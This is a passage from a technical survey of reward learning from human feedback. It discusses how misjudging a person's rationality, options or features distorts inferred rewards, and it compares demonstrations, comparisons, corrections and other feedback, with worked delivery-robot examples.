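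A fitted β can also compensate for some systematic biases. When the simulated human was both short-sighted and overly influenced by extreme rewards, fitting β reduced normalised regret from 0.37 to 0.11, compared with 0.05 for a learner that knew the exact biases. Fitting β didn't help when the human overestimated the chance of good outcomes, or when the human was so short-sighted that all the candidate rewards explained their behaviour about equally well.

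Seven people then gave demonstrations and comparisons in a similar grid. The demonstrations were deliberately difficult, with the agent moving six times a second and sliding on if the person did not press a key. Fitting β significantly improved the rewards learned from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not those learned from comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The study shows that β can matter with real people, but outside a laboratory it may be hard to get someone to act on a reward that isn't their own.

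### Misjudging the alternatives

The learner can also be wrong about which options the human had. For example, Metz and colleagues assume that a demonstrator could have shown any possible trajectory, but few people can consider all of them, let alone carry them out.

Suppose a new dry path reaches the customer's door in five steps, but the owner hasn't heard about it and keeps steering the robot down the seven-step dry lane. If the robot assumes that the owner knows about the path, it has to explain why they prefer two extra steps. With β = 1, three such deliveries multiply the odds of a reward with no step penalty, relative to the true reward, by about 75. The odds of a reward that favours long routes rise even more.

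*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studied these errors with demonstrations in four simulated grids containing lava. The simulated human chose from one set of trajectories, while the robot assumed a different set. The table gives the average regret over 24 runs, measured against a robot that received the same demonstration but knew the human's real options.

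| Who has the best option | Options the robot assumes | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Some of the human's options and no others | 0.04 |
| Both | All of the human's options and some others | −0.04 |
| Both | Some of the human's options and some others | −0.001 |
| Only the robot's assumed set | All of the human's options and some others | 0.23 |
| Only the robot's assumed set | Some of the human's options and some others | 2.06 |

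The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes did not change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. The average regret is much higher in the last row because the human's choice can be the worst option in the set that the robot assumes. The robot then infers the opposite of what the human wants. A single run accounts for about half of that row's average, which suggests that such errors are rare but cause very high regret.

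The first two rows cancel out because the experiment treated both ways of assigning the two sets to the human and the robot as equally likely. If the human makes the same choice from either set, swapping the sets reverses the sign of the regret. Real blind spots need not be balanced this way. In another grid, the human considered only routes that ended at the goal, since people often take "goal" to mean the end. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several, inferred that the human had rejected routes that avoided the lava, and had a regret of 0.67.

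Freedman and colleagues suggest it may be safer to assume too many options than too few, which makes the error in the last row less likely. But a larger set is also more likely to contain an option the human overlooked, such as the new path. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) argues for underestimating the choice set instead. A robot that can show the alternatives can avoid much of this problem by asking for a comparison or checking whether the owner knows about the path.

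### Corrections about something the robot does not represent

Even if the learner knows the human's options and how reliably the human chooses among them, the true reward may depend on something the learner has no feature for. In the main example from Bobu and colleagues' 2018 paper, a person pushes a robot arm away from her body. The robot has no feature for its distance from people, but the push also moves the arm closer to the table, so the robot learns to stay near the table. The one-feature-at-a-time rule does not prevent this, because the robot still has to choose from the features it has.

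Their remedy is to check whether the push was an efficient way to change the known features. If u is the human's push, the robot finds u\*, the smallest push that would have changed those features by the same amount, and estimates

β = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

where k is the number of directions in which the human can push. Suppose there are two directions, and only a downward push changes the distance to the table. If the person pushes down by 1 unit and sideways by 3, then ‖u‖² is 10 and ‖u\*‖² is 1, so β is 0.11. Most of the effort did nothing to the table distance, so the person probably had another purpose. If they push sideways by only 0.5, β is 4.

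The robot converts this estimate into a probability p that the correction concerns a feature it knows, and scales the usual update:

w ← w + αp(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

With p = 1, this is the ordinary update for a push, and with p = 0, the weights stay the same. The value of p also depends on how well the new weights explain the corrected path, so the robot solves for p and the weights together.

To find out which values of β to expect, Bobu and colleagues recorded 12 people correcting a robot arm by pushing it as it carried a cup. They then calculated β from the same pushes with and without the relevant feature in the robot's model. β was significantly higher with the feature (p = 0.0017) and close to zero without it.

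A study of the full method, also with 12 participants, used four tasks in which the arm carried the cup too high or at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant feature in two tasks and lacked it in the other two. Where it lacked the feature, scaling the update significantly reduced regret (p = 0.001). Where it had the feature, the two updates did not differ significantly (p = 0.9991). Across all four tasks, participants reported less unintended learning with scaling (p = 0.0046), but their ratings of how well the robot understood or completed the task did not improve significantly.

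That is a reasonable result for a method that only prevents harm. The robot still doesn't learn to keep away from people. To learn that, it would need a new feature, such as one learned from the traces in FERL.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to demonstrations. The robot keeps a joint posterior over the weights and β, with the length of the weight vector fixed so that β has a definite scale. If β is low for every set of weights, no reward the robot can represent explains the demonstration well. The robot can then stop and ask for clarification, or ignore the demonstration and rely on its prior.

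In one example, a simulated expert kept the cup away from a person's body, a preference the robot could not represent. The posterior spread over all the weights at the lowest values of β. When a real person tried to keep the cup near the table, a preference the robot could represent, the robot identified the right weights with a moderately high β.

But a low β may mean either that the robot lacks a feature or that the person has poor control of the arm. Calibration with a known reward can help separate the two. With a large set of features, β may instead be high even though the inferred reward is wrong, because some wrong combination of features may explain any single demonstration well. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the robot to need many varied demonstrations before it can detect that no single reward explains them all.

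### What people mean when they prefer a clip

With comparisons, the learner can also be wrong about what the human is judging. The usual model assumes that people add up the rewards in each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, propose that people judge by regret instead. In a deterministic task without discounting, the regret of a clip ξ that runs from state s to state s′ is

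regret(ξ) = V(s) − [sum of the rewards in ξ + V(s′)]

and the Boltzmann rule then favours the clip with less regret.

In the earlier pair of clips, the robot either turns towards the dry lane or goes straight on, and neither clip reaches the mud. With penalties of 1 per step and 3 per muddy square, both clips have a total reward of −1, so the usual model predicts an even split. The turn leaves a reward of −6 still to come and has a regret of 0, while going straight on leaves −9 and has a regret of 3. With β = 1, the regret model predicts that the owner will prefer the turn 95 per cent of the time.

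If the owner judges by regret but the learner assumes the owner judges by summed rewards, the learned reward for turning will be 3 higher than for going straight on. The learner has fitted the advantage of each action, Q(s, a) − V(s), and uses it as the reward. This is harmless on the same street, because the advantage is the true reward after potential shaping with V as the potential. But if the mud dries up, the robot will still avoid the short lane.

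Knox and colleagues tested the summed-reward and regret models on people's preferences between short clips from a grid-based delivery game with a known reward. Regret predicted the preferences better than summed reward, and the rewards learned with it led to better policies. They also proved that a learner with enough data can recover a reward with the right optimal policies under the regret model, but not always under the summed-reward model.

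One weakness of the regret model is that it assumes people know how well the task could go from the end of each clip, which is doubtful for an unfamiliar game. Another is that the learner has to compute V for every reward it considers. People's answers also depend on how researchers ask. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that they could move people's preferences towards a chosen model, for example by training them in it or showing them the quantities it uses. Besides choosing a model that fits people better, a designer can therefore change how preferences are collected so that they fit the model.

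### When the human is still learning

An owner who has just moved to the area may try both lanes several times before settling on one. Their preferences are fixed, but their early choices do not reflect them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from such a person's actions without seeing the rewards they receive.

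Suppose first that the observer knows only that the person is a no-regret learner, meaning that their average loss per decision approaches zero. For a single repeated choice, the observer can do almost as well as the person by predicting that their last action was the best one, but it can't recover the rest of the reward. Someone who takes the dry lane every day from the start has no regret whether they hate mud or are indifferent between the lanes, so the observer can't tell which is true. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no algorithm can rule out a persistent error, however long it watches.

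The observer can learn more if the person is Boltzmann-rational about estimates that gradually approach the true values. It can then infer the reward from how often the person takes each action. With two lanes and β = 1, the estimated difference in value is

ln(number of dry-lane choices / number of muddy-lane choices)

If the true difference is 1, an experienced owner takes the dry lane 73 per cent of the time. Suppose a new owner splits their first 20 deliveries equally between the lanes and then behaves like an experienced one. The expected counts give an estimated difference of 0.78 after 100 deliveries and 0.98 after 1,000. The early exploration matters less as deliveries accumulate, and under suitable assumptions about how fast the person learns, the average error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations.

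The bound is weaker when the person rarely takes some actions, and it requires the observer to know β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that an observer can also match this person's eventual policy at a similar rate. The work is entirely theoretical and covers people who are discovering what they like, not people whose preferences change. Losey and O'Malley's Kalman filter allows for gradual changes in preferences, but not for a period of exploration.

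### When a small error stays small

Every model of a person is slightly wrong, so it matters how much a small error in the model can change the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2023) proves that, in the worst case, a small change in behaviour can cause an arbitrarily large error in the reward. It also proves that the reward error is at most proportional to the model error under certain conditions, the most important of which concerns how sharply the likelihood peaks as the reward varies.

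The fork shows how both can be true. With β = 1, an owner who takes the dry lane 99.9 per cent of the time appears to value it 6.9 more than the muddy one. At 99.99 per cent, the difference is 9.2. This change of 0.09 percentage points raises the estimate by 2.3, whereas the same change from an even split would raise it by less than 0.004. Errors about how often people make very rare choices therefore distort the size of the weights most, although here the robot would take the dry lane in either case.

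Errors in some parts of the model matter more than errors in others. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows that the standard models are not, in general, robust to a wrong discount factor or transition rule. For example, an owner who discounts heavily may take a lane because its mud is far away, and a learner that assumes the owner is patient will conclude that they barely mind mud. A wrong β is less serious when the learner has unlimited data of one kind and the scale of the reward is free, because it then only rescales the reward. It did more harm in the examples above because the learner had few answers, combined two kinds of feedback, or considered only rewards of a fixed size.

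In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate find that even mild misspecification can make these errors very large. This is a worst-case result, so it does not conflict with the more favourable bound, which depends on conditions that a particular task may not meet. It also means that accurately predicting what people do is weak evidence that a model has inferred the right reward.

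### Questions chosen by a mistaken model

A learner that chooses its own questions uses its model of the human both to select each question and to interpret the answer. Suppose the owner answers with β = 1. As before, the longer fork is then worth 0.72 bits and the first fork only 0.16. If the learner assumes β = 5, it calculates 1.00 and 0.94 bits, so the two questions seem almost equally informative. If it then deducts an extra 0.1 bits for the longer fork because that fork takes more time to show, it asks about the first fork. The owner answers that question wrongly 27 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for the longer fork, but the learner treats the answer as nearly certain to be right.

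Ghosal and colleagues separated these two effects by giving simulated learners the correct β either only for choosing what to ask or only for interpreting the answers. The correct β mattered most for choosing what to ask when comparisons were much more reliable than demonstrations but the learner assumed β = 1 for both. It mattered most for interpreting the answers when the learner overestimated every β and demonstrations were the most reliable. In their user study, fitting β helped most clearly when the learner chose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001).

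Missing features are harder to discover when a robot chooses its questions by expected information gain. If the robot has no feature for its distance from people, two paths that differ only in that distance have identical features, so comparing them has an expected information gain of zero. The robot will never ask for that comparison, even though the answer could reveal the missing feature. A learner that also asks some questions at random, or lets people correct it without being asked, has a chance of receiving feedback that its model can't explain.

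## What each kind of feedback costs, and how kinds are combined

Most experiments so far measure sample efficiency by counting queries. Teaching a robot also takes a person's time and mental or physical effort, and the learner needs computation to choose its questions. Reducing one of these four can increase another. ARC learned more from each critique than a faster rule did, but took more than 14 minutes to choose each trajectory. Computation also takes up the person's time whenever they have to wait for the next question. Asking for whole demonstrations instead of single actions reduces the number of queries but makes each answer longer. A supervisor whose robot needs two corrections in an hour does little physical work but still spends the hour watching.

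### What one answer demands and how much it can reveal

A reply with n possible values carries at most log₂ n bits of information. The table applies this limit to five kinds of feedback and adds measurements from studies with people.

| Kind | What the human must be able to do | Most information in one answer | Time or effort measured with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action query | Name the best action in an isolated state | log₂ of the number of actions (2 bits for four actions) | Very little, because programs gave nearly all the answers |
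| Demonstration | Carry out the whole task well | log₂ of the number of actions for every step (18 bits for nine steps and four actions) | Ibarz and colleagues: 12 to 84 minutes of play for three to nine episodes of an Atari game |
| Correction | Notice a fault in the motion and push the robot in a better direction | 1 bit if the only options are the robot's path and the corrected one; more if the learner considers every possible push | Bajcsy and colleagues: less force and less time pushing with a robot that learned than with one that did not |
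| Comparison | Watch two clips and pick the better one | 1 bit, or 1.6 bits with an "about equal" option | Christiano and colleagues: three to five seconds for clips of one or two seconds |
| Critique | Watch one trajectory and mark its good and bad parts | 1 bit per step (8 bits for eight steps) | None; Rahtz and colleagues estimated 90 seconds for the related job of sketching a reward curve over 50 frames |

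The learner often gets much less information than the maximum. Nine steps of a delivery could carry 18 bits, but an owner who has steered the robot into a narrow lane has no more choices to make, so the whole trip gives at most 1 bit. Cui and Niekum's simulated critics typically divided eight steps into two or three segments. Eight steps can be labelled with three segments or fewer in only 58 ways, so such a critique carries at most 5.9 bits.

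Readers cannot use the last column to rank the five kinds of feedback, because the studies used different people, tasks and measures. It does show where evidence is missing. Action queries and critiques seem to take people little time, but hardly anyone has measured how long they take.

### Why the best kind depends on the number of answers

Larian and colleagues compared demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops by the size of the feasible reward region each leaves, which is the set of reward weights that fit the answers. In a small grid with two features, they drew random queries of one kind and found this region, repeating the process 100 times for each number of queries. With five queries, demonstrations left the smallest region, followed by comparisons, corrections and stops. With unlimited error-free feedback, comparisons left the smallest region, followed by corrections,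 demonstrations and stops.

A third lane at the first fork, dry but twelve steps long, shows how the order can change. Every delivery starts at the fork. The owner's true penalties are again 1 per step (c) and a further 3 per muddy square (m), so the seven-step dry lane has a return of −7, the muddy lane −10 and the new lane −12.

The owner demonstrates the seven-step lane. This demonstration gives two constraints because the owner rejected two alternatives. Rejecting the muddy lane implies m ≥ 1.5c, as before, and rejecting the longer dry lane implies c ≥ 0. Further demonstrations from the fork only repeat these constraints.

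Each comparison gives one constraint, but it can involve two lanes that the owner would never take. If the owner prefers the muddy lane to the twelve-step one, then m ≤ 4c, a constraint that no demonstration from this fork could reveal. The table shows how much of the weight space remains.

| Feedback | Share of the weight space that remains |
|---|---|
| One comparison, whichever pair it uses | 50% |
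| One demonstration | 9.4% |
| Any number of demonstrations | 9.4% |
| All three comparisons | 5.5% |

In the experiments with limited budgets, demonstrations left the smallest region at every budget from 1 to 20 queries, so the experiments did not reach the point where comparisons overtake demonstrations. Comparisons came close only at 15 queries or more. Larian and colleagues count a demonstration as one query however long it takes, so these results compare how many answers people gave, not how long they took.

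They state that, with unlimited feedback, comparisons leave a strictly smaller region than each of the other kinds. In their model, every demonstration, correction or stop is equivalent to one or more comparisons, so a complete set of comparisons never leaves a larger region, but the region is not always strictly smaller. Suppose the owner cares only about the number of steps, so that there is a single weight between −1 and 1. Every constraint then multiplies this weight by some number and can determine only its sign. The first informative demonstration or comparison eliminates half the range, and no later answer of either kind can eliminate any more, so the two regions are the same size.

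The same thing happens with two features at the original fork, where the only possible comparison gives the same constraint as the demonstration. A supplement to the paper excludes such cases by assuming that at least one comparison adds a constraint that the other kind of feedback does not imply. The main text omits this assumption, although the proof depends on it. For corrections, the assumption can hold only if there are at least two starting states. All three lanes in the example start at the same fork, so corrections there can reveal everything that comparisons can.

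### Emergency stops and an ideal teacher

A stop compares the rest of a planned trajectory with standing still. It came last in both rankings because it gives information only about the features on that one trajectory. But people do not stop a robot at random moments. In a second task, a grid with lava, Larian and colleagues gave the learner randomly selected feedback, and stops led to less regret than comparisons. The stops were concentrated just before the robot would have entered the lava, which had by far the largest weight in the reward. Two random trajectories rarely differed in how much lava they touched, so many of the comparisons were uninformative. A learner that chose its pairs by information gain would probably avoid many such comparisons.

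The same paper introduces Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), which works out what feedback a teacher should give if they already know the true reward:

1. It lists every distinct constraint that feedback in any of the training environments could provide.
2. It selects the environment that provides the most constraints, then the one that adds the most new ones, until the selected environments cover the whole list.
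3. It selects individual pieces of feedback from those environments in the same way.

Larian and colleagues tested HSCOT on two sets of 50 grids, holding back 10 grids in each set to measure regret. They compared it with the same amount of randomly drawn feedback and ran each test 10 times. In the set without lava, HSCOT had no regret on the held-back grids with any kind of feedback. In the lava set its regret was close to zero, while random feedback left some regret in both sets. HSCOT also needed fewer environments. In the lava set, it used an average of 5.5 with demonstrations, against 7.1 for random feedback, and 12.0 with stops, against 15.0. Stops were the weakest kind of feedback even when HSCOT selected them. In the supplement's maps of all 50 lava grids, the average regret was 0.188 with stops and zero with the other three kinds.

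The paper also reports that HSCOT covered every constraint on its list, but it does so by design, since the procedure runs until all of them are covered. A robot's owner could not use HSCOT directly, because it needs the reward weights as an input. Its results show how little feedback a learner could need from a perfect teacher. The tests compared HSCOT only with random feedback, so they do not show how close a learner could get to those results by choosing its own questions.

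### Starting with a demonstration

Demonstrations narrow down the reward quickly and comparisons can narrow it further, so a learner could start with demonstrations and then move to comparisons, as Ibarz and colleagues did in Atari games. Palan and colleagues introduced DemPref, a version for robots, in 2019, and Bıyık and colleagues developed it further. The learner uses the demonstrations to form an initial posterior over the weights, then asks for comparisons until the best remaining question isn't worth asking.

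In simulation, adding one demonstration to 10 comparisons improved the accuracy of the learned reward as much as adding 20 more comparisons in a driving task, 25 in a moon-landing game and 10 in a task where a robot arm reached for a goal. In the reaching task, three demonstrations gave worse results than one, though still better than none. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of giving good demonstrations with the arm, since poor ones can lead the learner to assign high probability to the wrong weights.

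Their formula for the initial posterior may contribute to such errors. For a demonstration ξ, it is

P(w | ξ) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·Φ(ξ))

This omits the denominator of the Boltzmann rule, which also depends on w. At the first fork, the dry lane has features (7, 0), so a demonstration of it raises the probability of weights that reward extra steps, although the owner was only avoiding mud. The full rule would use the difference between the two lanes, (3, −2). Measuring features relative to the average of the two lanes would largely fix the problem, because the demonstration would then count as (1.5, −1), which has the same direction as that difference. In most of their experiments, Bıyık and colleagues set β to 0.02 for demonstrations, which limits how far one demonstration can shift the posterior either way.

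Fifteen people used both DemPref and Bayesian IRL to teach a real Fetch arm to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and staying low. Each person gave one demonstration and 15 comparisons for DemPref, and five demonstrations for Bayesian IRL. The researchers chose these numbers because they led to similar accuracy with a simulated person. Participants thought the robot trained with DemPref did the task better, and they would rather use that system again (p < 0.05 for both). Many had struggled to steer the arm from a keyboard. The reward learned from demonstrations alone often put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle, and when the obstacle was closer to the robot in a test scene, the arm sometimes did not try to reach the goal.

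Participants did not find DemPref significantly easier to use (p = 0.297). In this study, they waited about 45 seconds for each volume-removal question, or about 11 minutes over 15 comparisons.

### Whether demonstrations should always come first

Bıyık and colleagues prove that if the learner chooses comparisons by expected information gain, asking for them after the demonstrations gives at least as much information as asking for them before. The proof divides the total information into what the demonstrations provide, which is the same in either order, and what the comparisons add. The comparisons should add more when they come second, because the learner can then choose ones that fill the gaps left by the demonstrations.

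The argument is sound for a single comparison, since the learner picks the question that adds most to the demonstrations it has seen. For a series of comparisons, it relies on the assumption that picking the best next question each time is at least as good as asking the questions the learner would have chosen without the demonstrations, which is not always true.

Suppose four rewards are equally likely, and each makes a different route the owner's favourite. When asked for a demonstration, the owner takes their favourite route 45 per cent of the time and the other routes about 18 per cent of the time each. The learner can also ask for two comparisons, which the owner answers without error. Each comparison can separate one reward from the other three or split the four into two pairs.

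If the comparisons come first, the first narrows the four candidate rewards to two and the second identifies the right one, so the learner gains 2 bits. If the demonstration comes first, it raises one reward's probability to 0.45, and the most informative comparison then tests whether that reward is the right one. If it is not, three candidates remain, and the second comparison cannot always identify the right one. In this order, the demonstration and both comparisons give only 1.6 bits on average.

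The theorem also assumes that the human would give the same demonstration whatever the learner had asked before. A learner that can choose where a demonstration starts might do better to ask for a few comparisons first and then request a demonstration from a state where it is still unsure.

Bıyık and colleagues simulated learning from one demonstration and 15 comparisons in four tasks, using 100 random rewards for each. Accuracy was consistently but only slightly higher when the demonstration came first. Leaving out the demonstration lowered accuracy much more, especially in the first few questions. Starting with demonstrations is therefore a reasonable default, mainly because the learner can then use them from the beginning.

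### Ten minutes of someone's time

Whether to ask for a demonstration depends on how long each answer takes. Suppose an owner has ten minutes. They could spend all ten answering comparisons, or spend two setting up the robot and giving a demonstration, then eight answering comparisons. We assume that the demonstration replaces 20 comparisons, as it did in the driving simulation.

| Time per comparison | Comparisons only | One demonstration, then comparisons |
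|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds, with very short clips | 120 | 96, plus 20 for the demonstration = 116 |
| 20 seconds, with longer clips | 30 | 24, plus 20 for the demonstration = 44 |
| 50 seconds, including 45 seconds of waiting | 12 | 9, plus 20 for the demonstration = 29 |

The demonstration takes two minutes and replaces 20 comparisons, so it saves the owner time if each comparison takes more than six seconds. At five seconds per comparison, skipping the demonstration is slightly faster. If it replaced only 10 comparisons, as in the reaching task, it would save time only if each comparison took more than 12 seconds.

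Computation time can also change the best plan, as the last row shows. The owner answers as quickly as in the first row, but the learner takes so long to generate each question that the demonstration more than doubles the value of the ten minutes. Choosing questions in batches would reduce the wait and make comparisons competitive again.

These calculations assume a good demonstration. In the simulations, a program that knew the true reward steered the robot, but many participants in the Fetch study found steering hard. A poor two-minute demonstration that replaced only five comparisons would take longer than the comparisons, even at 20 seconds each. The calculations also assume that a demonstration saves the same number of comparisons at every level of accuracy, but the simulations measured the saving at only one level for each task.

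### One reward for three kinds of feedback

People may not want to give different kinds of feedback in a fixed order. Someone teaching a robot arm to attach a chair leg might guide it through the whole task, correct the angle of the leg on the next attempt, and later rank several attempts. Mehta and Losey designed a system that accepts demonstrations, corrections and comparisons in any order.

If the robot knows the relevant features, it can combine demonstrations, corrections and rankings by multiplying their likelihoods, each with its own β. But a robot new to a factory may have no feature for the angle of a chair leg, so Mehta and Losey replace the weighted sum of features with a neural network and train it to score the human's input higher than nearby alternatives. For a demonstration, the system creates the alternatives by deforming the demonstrated path. A correction comes with the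 robot's original path, and a ranking already contains the trajectories to compare.

The system trains several networks, which lets it estimate its uncertainty about the reward and generate trajectories whose ranking should reduce that uncertainty. It then finds the robot's new path by constrained optimisation, because reinforcement learning would need trial and error, which is slow and may be unsafe when a person is holding the arm. In a user study, participants preferred this system to imitation-learning methods that also combined several kinds of feedback, and its trajectories were closer to what they intended.

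The training rule requires the alternatives to be worse than what the human did. This is plausible for a careful demonstration, but if the person's hand shakes, some of the deformed paths may be smoother and better, and the network will learn the wrong preference. Nearby alternatives also leave out larger choices. Small deformations of a path down the dry lane might include brushing against a wall, but not taking the muddy lane. To learn how the owner weighs mud against distance, the robot would need a comparison or correction that involves both lanes.

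### Letting the learner choose the kind of question

Jeon and colleagues suggested that a learner could use expected information gain to choose between kinds of feedback. Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues put this into practice in *INQUIRE* for demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and yes-or-no verdicts on a single trajectory. These match four ways of teaching a machine that Koppol, Admoni and Simmons identified in 2021: showing, categorising, sorting and evaluating.

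INQUIRE treats every answer as a division of trajectories into an accepted set and a rejected set. A demonstration accepts one trajectory and rejects all the others from the same state, whereas a comparison accepts one and rejects one. The probability of an answer is then

P(answer | w) = [sum of exp(β w·Φ(ξ)) over the accepted trajectories] / [the same sum over accepted and rejected trajectories]

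The learner can't list every trajectory, so it works with a random sample of trajectories from its current state. It calculates exp(β w·Φ(ξ)) for each sampled trajectory under each candidate reward, and uses these values to score questions of all four kinds. It then asks the highest-scoring question across all four kinds.

Fitzgerald and colleagues tested it with a simulated teacher in four tasks. When all kinds of question cost the same, the learner's choices largely agreed with DemPref's fixed order. In three tasks, it asked for one demonstration and then switched to comparisons, though in a moon-landing game it occasionally returned to demonstrations. In the fourth task, where demonstrations were unavailable, it asked for corrections in the first 14 to 18 questions and then for comparisons.

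INQUIRE performed better on average than learners that used only one kind of feedback, and better than a version of DemPref that always began with three demonstrations. Its advantage was clearest when the learner had to ask all 20 questions from the same starting state. A second demonstration from that state is nearly a copy of the first, so a learner that keeps asking for demonstrations learns little more. When the starting state changed with each question, demonstrations remained informative for longer.

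To include cost, Fitzgerald and colleagues assigned 20 units to a demonstration, 15 to a correction, 10 to a comparison and 5 to a yes-or-no verdict. They chose these numbers as an example and did not measure them. With these costs, the learner asked for many more verdicts. Its score for a question is

information gain / log(cost)

Using the logarithm of the cost favours high-cost questions. Suppose a demonstration costs 20 and would give 2 bits, while a verdict costs 5 and would give 1 bit. The verdict gives twice as much information per unit of cost, but dividing by the natural logarithm of the cost gives 0.67 for the demonstration and 0.62 for the verdict, so the learner asks for the demonstration. The score also depends on the unit of cost. If the unit were ten times larger, the costs would be 2 and 0.5, and the verdict would have a negative score because the logarithm of 0.5 is negative.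 Dividing by the cost itself would avoid both problems.

The simulated teacher always gave the best answer available, and the learner used β = 20 for every kind of feedback. Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that people's mistakes have different consequences for different kinds of feedback. A clumsy demonstration may still show roughly what the person wants, whereas a mistaken verdict means the opposite of what the person intended. They suggest a separate β for each kind. A learner with realistic values of β might ask for fewer verdicts, even if people can give them quickly.

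### Training on six kinds of feedback

Metz and colleagues compared a wider range of feedback on harder tasks. They trained neural reward models in ten environments, including simulated walking robots and highway driving, on 10,000 simulated examples of each kind:

- Ratings score a segment from 1 to 10.
- Comparisons state which of two segments is better.
- Demonstrations show an expert's behaviour, which the reward model learns to score above random behaviour.
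- Corrections pair a segment with an expert's better attempt from the same starting state.
- Descriptions give the average reward for a group of similar states and actions.
- Descriptive preferences state which of two such groups is better.

The demonstrations and corrections came from the same expert attempts, so they differed mainly in what the reward model compared the expert with.

In three environments, at least one kind of feedback led to a policy as good as the expert's. In others, such as Ant and Swimmer, all the learned rewards did much worse than the true one. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally gave the best results, although demonstrations were best in Swimmer. Comparisons, the usual choice for training reward networks, had no consistent advantage.

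This ranking is a poor guide to what people should provide. The simulated descriptions were averages of the true reward, so they gave the learner direct access to the function it was supposed to infer. A person would have to score thousands of groups of joint positions and movements, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be difficult to collect. The test also gave each kind the same number of examples, regardless of how much human time they would take. At three to five seconds each, 10,000 comparisons would take between 8 and 14 hours, while most people could not provide 10,000 expert demonstrations with a simulated walking robot.

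Metz and colleagues then added errors to the feedback. Rewards learned from descriptions were the most robust, while those learned from ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward. In the HalfCheetah task, moderate noise sometimes improved the final policy, particularly with corrections. The researchers suggest that noise may stop the network from relying too heavily on pairs that are almost equally good. They used similar levels of noise for every kind of feedback, but people may make far more mistakes with one kind than another, as participants did in Ghosal and colleagues' study.

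A high correlation with the true reward did not guarantee a good policy. In Ant, the learned rewards correlated closely with the true reward, but the policies were far from optimal. In Humanoid, rewards learned from demonstrations had a low correlation with the true reward but led to nearly expert performance. An experiment that measures only the accuracy of the learned reward may therefore rank kinds of feedback differently from one that measures the robot's performance.

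To combine the six kinds of feedback, Metz and colleagues averaged the predictions of their separate reward models, either equally or with more weight on the more certain models. In HalfCheetah, the combination matched the best single kind. In Walker2d, it did no better than the average single kind and sometimes did worse. Preliminary tests suggested that combining a few selected kinds works better than using all six.
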